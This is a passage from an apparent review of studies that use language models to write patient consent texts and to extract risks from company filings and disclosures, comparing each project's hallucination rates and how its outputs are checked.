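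*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities and found that they diverged. The study compared consent texts for 70 patients at a Beijing hospital who were about to receive targeted drugs, mostly for rheumatic diseases. Physicians had written one text for each patient as part of normal care, and DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote another from the patient's record. Both texts had to cover the treatment's benefits, risks and alternatives.

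Three rheumatologists scored the texts without knowing who had written them. Two other physicians then compared every clinical statement with the patient's record, and a third settled disagreements. The scores below are medians, and the last three rows show how many texts contained at least one error.

| Measure | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 60 | 50 |
| Risks | 15 | 11 |
| Alternatives | 5 | 1 |
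| Information fidelity | 4 | 4 |
| Texts with hallucinations | 19 (27.1%) | 0 |
| Texts with inaccuracies | 7 (10.0%) | 5 (7.1%) |
| Texts with omissions | 6 (8.6%) | 14 (20.0%) |

The model's texts scored higher on risks than the physicians' texts, but more than a quarter of the model's texts contained hallucinations, while none of the physicians' did. The hallucinations were mostly plausible medical inferences presented as facts about the patient. The differences in inaccuracies and omissions were small enough to be due to chance, although the omission figures suggest that a model could help physicians notice something they had left out.

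The overall score mostly measured coverage, since nine of its 13 items concerned the required content and only one concerned fidelity. Even with the patients' records, the rheumatologists found no significant difference between the two groups on the fidelity item. The difference became clear only when the other physicians traced each statement to its source.

The physicians may also have introduced fewer hallucinations because they made fewer claims. A typical physician's text scored only 1 for alternatives, so it contained little about them to check. The study did not vary the number of sections the model had to fill, so it cannot show whether the template encouraged the model's hallucinations. The researchers recommend keeping phrases such as "information not provided" where the record lacks something, which allows the model to leave a gap.

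### Quotations from company documents

US listed companies must describe their main risks in an annual report called a 10-K. Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs*, built a system that turns these descriptions into comparable lists for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. It works in three stages:

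1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the risk section, which is typically 4,000 to 20,000 words long. It writes a short label for each risk and supplies a supporting quotation.
2. An embedding model assigns each quotation to the closest of 140 risk categories.
3. An LLM judge scores from 1 to 5 how well the quotation fits the category, and the system keeps only scores of 4 and 5.

The second stage gives every risk a category, even if none is suitable, so the judge has many assignments to remove. Of 16,615 proposed assignments, about a third scored 1 or 2, and the system kept 10,688 (64%). In one unsuitable set of assignments, the second stage had put passages about telecommunications rules and company mergers in the category for approval of medicines and medical devices, because they also mentioned regulatory approval.

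A quotation for each risk lets the reader check the entry, but the paper describes no step that checks the quotation against the filing. The judge compares it only with the category description, so a quotation that Claude invented or altered would pass as long as it suited the category. The researchers already have each risk section as plain text, so they could search it for the exact quotation with almost no extra work.

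The system then keeps only the best quotation in each category for each company. This makes companies easy to compare but can omit risks, since a filing that describes two separate cybersecurity threats gets only one entry.

To validate the system, Dolphin and colleagues tested whether companies in the same industry had similar risks. On average, risk similarity was 63% higher for pairs of companies within an industry than for pairs from different industries, although the system had no industry codes. This is good evidence that the categories reflect a company's business, but weaker evidence that the lists are faithful to the source documents. A model that added typical banking risks to every bank's list from stored knowledge would also make banks look alike.

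The banks' results also suggest that the system omits some risks. It listed interest rate risk for 10 of the 12 banks but credit risk for only six. A bank's risk section would normally discuss borrowers who fail to repay, so the system may have missed those passages, assigned them to neighbouring categories or rejected them at the last stage. The paper does not compare the lists with complete ones made by people, so the share of risks that the system misses is unknown.

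*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) relied more on ordinary software and on people. It examined which AI risks large companies acknowledge in public, using a sample of 200 companies and 539 documents, including annual reports, ethics principles and other policies.

Code searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfake", and copied the text around each match, producing 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 then marked whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 types of risk, and supplied a quotation as evidence. For each company and risk, a human reviewer used the quotation, the copied passage and the original document to decide whether the company had acknowledged the risk.

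This design avoids several of the problems with lists. The model answers yes or no for each of the 24 risks, so it does not write entries or reword sentences. Hedges do little harm, because a company that warns its AI "may" perpetuate bias has acknowledged the risk. The model can also answer no for every risk. In the study, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks, and none of the 100 acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI.

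The model agreed with human coders on whether a passage acknowledged a risk at least as well as the coders agreed with one another. Agreement between the model and individual coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. The low end of the human range shows that the question is difficult, because a passage can mention privacy and AI without clearly presenting one as a risk of the other.

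The final review probably removed most labels that wrongly showed a company acknowledging a risk. It is less likely to have found acknowledgements that were missed, because the reviewer started from the model's labels, and the model received only passages that contained a search term. A company that described a risk in unusual words could therefore appear not to have acknowledged it. The researchers also invited companies to correct the record or add documents, but only 16 responded.

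### How the projects compare

The projects differ in purpose, so the table does not rank them. RiskRAG and LITMUS were not meant to report what a single document contains.

| Project | Copied text | Rewritten text | What gets checked | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's scan of mitigations | Names and descriptions, where available | Names that the document lacked | Extracted measures, against the documents | Researchers |
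| AI Model Risk Catalog | Sentences that GPT-4o retypes for reference | All entries | Agreement on 50 cards; consistency and accuracy of all entries | Researchers |
| RiskRAG | None in the final list | Risks from other models' cards and from incident reports | Similarity to reference answers; results for ten models | Software; researchers |
| Company filings | One quotation per risk, retyped by Claude | Risk labels | Fit between quotation and category | LLM judge |
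| LITMUS | Web evidence | The use and the risk, combined into a claim | Support from the evidence; a sample of 50 records | Language model; three experts |
| Company disclosures | Passages, copied by code | None; the output is yes or no | Every combination of company and risk | Human reviewer |
| Consent forms | None required | The whole text | Every clinical statement, against the patient's record | Two physicians, with a third for disagreements |

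Human checking limited the size of some projects. The MIT team read 13 documents, and the physicians checked 140 consent texts. The system for company filings handles 500 companies a year without a person reading each entry.

The larger projects, the AI Model Risk Catalog and the filings system, both have a model retype sentences from the source, but neither paper describes a search to confirm that those sentences occur there. Ordinary software could do this search, and reviewers could then spend their time looking for lost hedges, merged risks and missing entries.
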